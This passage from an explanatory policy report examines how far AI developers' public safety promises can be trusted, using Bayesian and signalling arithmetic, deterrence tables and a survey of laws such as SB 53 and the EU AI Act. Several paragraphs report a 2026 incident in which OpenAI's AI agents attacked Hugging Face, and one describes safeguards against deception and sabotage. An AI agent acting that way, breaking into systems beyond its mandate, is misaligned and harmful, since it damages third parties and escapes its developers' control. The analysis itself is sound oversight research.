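OpenAI had tried a smaller version before Altman made his promise. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot, from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted from it, though they expect more openness in future. The access was still worthwhile, because they found flaws that OpenAI then repaired.

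Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more flexible. That fear is reasonable, but judging a model's risks can require the details they want to protect. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept, because protecting intellectual property makes full access expensive and awkward.

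Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize Anthropic, saying that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The evaluators probably can't review everything, but they can check a specific claim, such as whether a paused training run really stopped and what had changed when it restarted. The public had to rely mainly on the companies' own statements about the pauses of 2026.

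## How much weight a public commitment deserves

Most people who hear a promise from an AI developer can't read the company's internal documents, and a court may not see them for years. Anyone can still ask how much the promise reveals about the company and what the company would lose by breaking it.

### What a promise reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a first answer. The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't describe any real company. Suppose half of all firms are keepers, which will keep a certain safety promise even when it becomes expensive, and half are breakers, which won't. Suppose also that 90 percent of keepers would make the promise, and that 80 percent of breakers would make it too, because it is free and customers like it. For a firm that makes the promise,

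probability of a keeper = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 53 percent.

Hearing the promise has moved the listener only from 50 percent to 53. Now suppose the listener sees the firm bear a cost, such as losing a large contract, that 60 percent of keepers would bear but only 10 percent of breakers. Starting again from 50 percent,

probability of a keeper = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 86 percent.

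How much an action changes the probability that a developer is a keeper depends on how differently keepers and breakers behave, not on how much money the action costs. If 90 percent of keepers and 85 percent of breakers would pause training after their agents broke into another company, a pause raises that probability from 50 percent to only 51. Refusing to make a promise can be stronger evidence than making one. In the first example, 10 percent of keepers and 20 percent of breakers make no promise, so not making one lowers the probability from 50 percent to 33.

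Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers, and people will disagree about them, but the formula at least helps them identify what they disagree about. Someone who thinks 40 percent of breakers would have refused the Pentagon's terms as Anthropic did, rather than 10 percent, should end up at 60 percent instead of 86.

The promise in the example is close to *cheap talk*, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a statement can convey. One party knows a fact, and the other has to act on what the first party says about it. Suppose the fact is how safe a new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants to treat the model exactly as its safety warrants, while the developer wants treatment that is better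 by an amount b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the treatment it wants and the treatment the model gets.

If the public took the developer's number literally, the developer would add b to it, so the public can believe only vaguer statements. When b is 0.1, the developer can credibly say whether safety is above or below 0.3, but nothing more exact. A developer at 0.3 would like to be treated as 0.4. The public would treat it as 0.15 (the middle of the lower range) if it said "low" and as 0.65 (the middle of the upper range) if it said "high". These are equally far from 0.4, so it gains nothing by lying. Once b reaches 0.25, the public can learn nothing from the developer's statements.

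Cheap talk can therefore be informative when speaker and listener want nearly the same thing. Zuckerberg's argument that advertisers dislike angry content is in effect a claim that b, the gap between their interests, is small. The model concerns facts rather than promises, but whether a company intends to keep its word is also a fact that only the company knows.

A *costly signal* is an act that would be too expensive for a company to copy if it didn't mean its promise. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained why the act must be harder for the insincere than for the sincere, not just expensive. Otherwise, both will do it.

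### When a fine deters

A promise can also be reliable because breaking it would be unprofitable. Under the condition introduced earlier, a firm that weighs only money keeps its word when G ≤ p × L + R. Suppose a developer has promised to finish certain safety tests before releasing a model. Skipping them would let it release the model a month early and earn an extra $50 million (G), but it would lose $5 million of business from customers and staff who suspected the breach (R). The table gives p × L + R for a low and a high chance that someone proves the breach.

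| Penalty (L) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5.1 million: breaks the promise | $5.9 million: breaks the promise |
| $100 million | $15 million: breaks the promise | $95 million: keeps it |
| $500 million | $55 million: keeps it | $455 million: keeps it |

The smallest fine that deters this firm is (G − R) ÷ p, where p is the chance of being caught. That is $450 million when p is 0.1 and $50 million when p is 0.9, so good inspectors can greatly reduce the fine needed. But they make almost no difference when the fine is $1 million, because the firm would break the promise even if it were certain to be caught.

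A gain of $50 million is modest for a leading developer. According to reported figures, Anthropic's revenue averaged about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. A small fine may still have some effect through R if a public finding that a developer broke the law drives away banks and hospitals that buy from it.

### The laws that can hold a developer to its word

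Several laws already impose penalties tied to companies' public statements or published safety frameworks. These laws vary widely in scope and maximum penalty.

| Law | What it binds a company to | Who checks | Largest penalty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, section 5 | Claims that affect consumers' choices | The FTC, when it investigates | Usually no fine for a first offense; over $50,000 for each breach of an FTC order | Facebook's $5 billion settlement in 2019 |
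| State deception laws | Similar claims | State attorneys general | Per violation: $2,500 in California, $5,000 in New Mexico | Two New Mexico cases against Meta in 2026: $375 million over child safety in March and $25 billion over users' data in October; pending suits against OpenAI |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own safety framework, its required reports and its statements about catastrophic risk | No routine inspector; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | Two public complaints about OpenAI |
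| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | A state office collects reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | An outside auditor; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None; framework and audit duties begin in 2028 |
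| European Union's AI Act | Duties to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever the company has promised | The European Commission's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission gained the power to fine model developers in August 2026 |

Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This standard works better for claims of fact than for promises, because a company that meant its promise and later changed its mind has not lied. In 2004, however, the FTC acted against a broken promise by Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' data, then rewrote its policy and rented out data it had already collected. The FTC called this unfair, and Gateway gave up the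 $4,608 it had earned. A company may therefore change its privacy promise for the future, but not for people who relied on the old one. No comparable group of customers relies on a promise to pause training, so deception law will seldom apply to a developer that openly withdraws one.

States can also use their deception laws against statements about AI safety. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. He had subpoenaed the company on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits they produced. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges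 it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

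No court has tested these claims. If California proves them, a judge could take away profits far larger than any fine under SB 53. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults. The Florida Attorney General filed a complaint against both OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company under the state's deceptive-practices law.

### How SB 53 turns a voluntary framework into a duty

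SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and what it does then. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

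A developer can also change its commitments. SB 53 requires it to publish a modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change, so the public may learn of the change after it has happened. The law was in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the company seems to have complied by publishing the new policy and its reasons the same day. The law therefore adds little risk to withdrawing a promise, though it does make breaking one riskier.

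Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused misleading statements companies made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The higher penalty would not have deterred the developer in the example above either, since 0.9 × $10 million + $5 million is only $14 million.

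The change to reportable incidents mattered more. A developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the harm is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law, and that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote it, regrets the narrower scope.

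SB 53 does raise p in one inexpensive way. It forbids developers to prevent employees who work on catastrophic risks from reporting a danger or a violation to the authorities, or to punish them for doing so, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. These employees are probably the most likely to notice a breach. The amendments removed the protection for contractors.

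New York's law follows California's closely. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators also cut the penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in two ways. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, and must report a critical incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

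The European law is different because its main duties don't depend on what a company has promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks (those large enough to affect the whole European market), report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code but still has the same duties. A fine of 3 percent of Anthropic's reported revenue for the first nine months of 2026 (about $33 billion) would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost more than the fine.

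### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework, its first model to reach that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

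OpenAI replied that the framework was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk was combined with an ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, although it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

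OpenAI's reading may be right, and ambiguous wording does not prove bad faith. But the company could have clarified the framework beforehand, and instead it settled the meaning in its own favor just as it released the product. If its explanation changed what the framework required, SB 53 obliged it to publish a modified framework, not only a note in a report on one model. The good-faith exception would probably not help OpenAI against the main charge, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework.

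The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the Midas Project complained again, this time about Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. That claim should be easier to settle, since it depends on whether the documents are public. When Bonta did sue, reports of the case described claims under California's older laws, so the penalties in SB 53 remain largely untested.

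### Auditors, and who pays them

Illinois is the first U.S. state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The state House passed the bill 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*), and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out what the auditor must do:

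- see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published;
- report whether the developer has substantially complied, and explain any material deviation;
- assess the developer's internal controls;
- disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have to state whether the developer had departed from its framework, instead of leaving outsiders to argue about the framework's wording. That could raise p considerably. The maximum penalty for a first violation is still $1 million, so the audit is likely to deter breaches mainly through the bad publicity from a critical report.

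The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. That arrangement can bias audits, as Esther Duflo and colleagues found in an experiment with pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, plants picked and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

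AI auditors have reputations to protect and may behave better, but judging a safety framework leaves more room for leniency than measuring smoke. DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee organizations that audit AI developers, and notes that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Auditors could then lose their licenses if they went easy on a client. Assigning auditors at random would address leniency more directly, but Illinois does not require it. Anthropic chose the evaluators who now work inside the company, though they also have good access.

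### Whether voluntary promises should count at all

An unsupported promise is nearly useless as a forecast of what a company will do, which is why it moves the estimate in the example only from 50 percent to 53. Toner and McCauley's verdict on self-governance can support giving voluntary commitments no weight at all, and Wang and colleagues add that such promises may do harm by giving the "illusion" that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing. But a promise also lets outsiders judge what the company does later. Anthropic had stated its limits on military use before the Pentagon threatened the company. Without that record, its refusal would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining over a contract.

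Others value voluntary commitments as standards that officials can later turn into law. The American state laws support this view. In SB 53, California's legislators wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frameworks, and that the legislators were making it compulsory because the companies' reporting was uneven. New York's legislators gave the same reason. But a law that copies an industry's practice also copies the weaknesses of that practice. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little more from developers than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

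A company that signs voluntary pledges may still oppose binding rules. OpenAI signed the White House and Seoul commitments, yet it opposed SB 53. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Voluntary pledges may also delay legislation by making it seem less urgent. The White House commitments were to last until laws covered the same issues, and more than three years later no federal law does, though no one knows whether Congress would have acted without them.

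A harder objection is that punishing broken promises encourages companies to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer that promises to stop training at a precise threshold can break the law by continuing, while one that promises to "consider" stopping can hardly break it. Recent frameworks do contain such language. But Google DeepMind was already describing its safeguards as recommendations in February 2025, before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic blamed competition and the lack of government action for weakening its commitments. A fine worth eight minutes of revenue is unlikely to have driven either decision, though larger penalties might lead companies to promise less in future.

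If stiffer penalties led firms to make fewer promises, the remaining promises could be more reliable. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the share of keepers making the promise fell from 90 percent to 80, and the share of breakers from 80 percent to 40. The probability that a firm making the promise would keep it would then rise from 53 percent to 67 percent (0.40 ÷ 0.60), but some honest firms would also have stopped making the promise. Lawmakers can limit that loss by setting minimum duties, as the European Union has done, so that a company can't avoid legal obligations by making no promises. They could also require public notice before a company weakens its framework. California's agreement with OpenAI already has a similar provision for changes in the company's control or mission.

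### Questions to ask of any commitment

1. Is it specific? A reader should be able to describe an act that would break it. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state both its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. "We put trust above revenue" does neither.
2. Can anyone outside the company check it? Anybody can look for an advertisement in a chatbot, but only someone with access to internal records can tell how much computing power a safety team received. If the promise depends on such records, the next thing to find out is who will see them, who chose that person and whether they may publish what they find.
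3. What would breaking it cost, compared with what the company would gain? The gain may grow every year, so a calculation from the year of the promise can be badly out of date.
4. How easily can the company change it? Some promises need a regulator's consent or advance notice to change, while others need only a new web page. A clause that releases the company whenever a rival misbehaves also counts as a way of changing the promise.
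5. Has the company kept it when keeping it was expensive? Years without a breach mean little if the company never had a reason to commit one.

Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude does well on the first two questions but less well on the others. It is credible for now, mainly because Anthropic earns plenty without ads and has little reason to break it. Keeping the promise would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic's commitments can be trusted if its income faltered while rivals earned billions from advertising.
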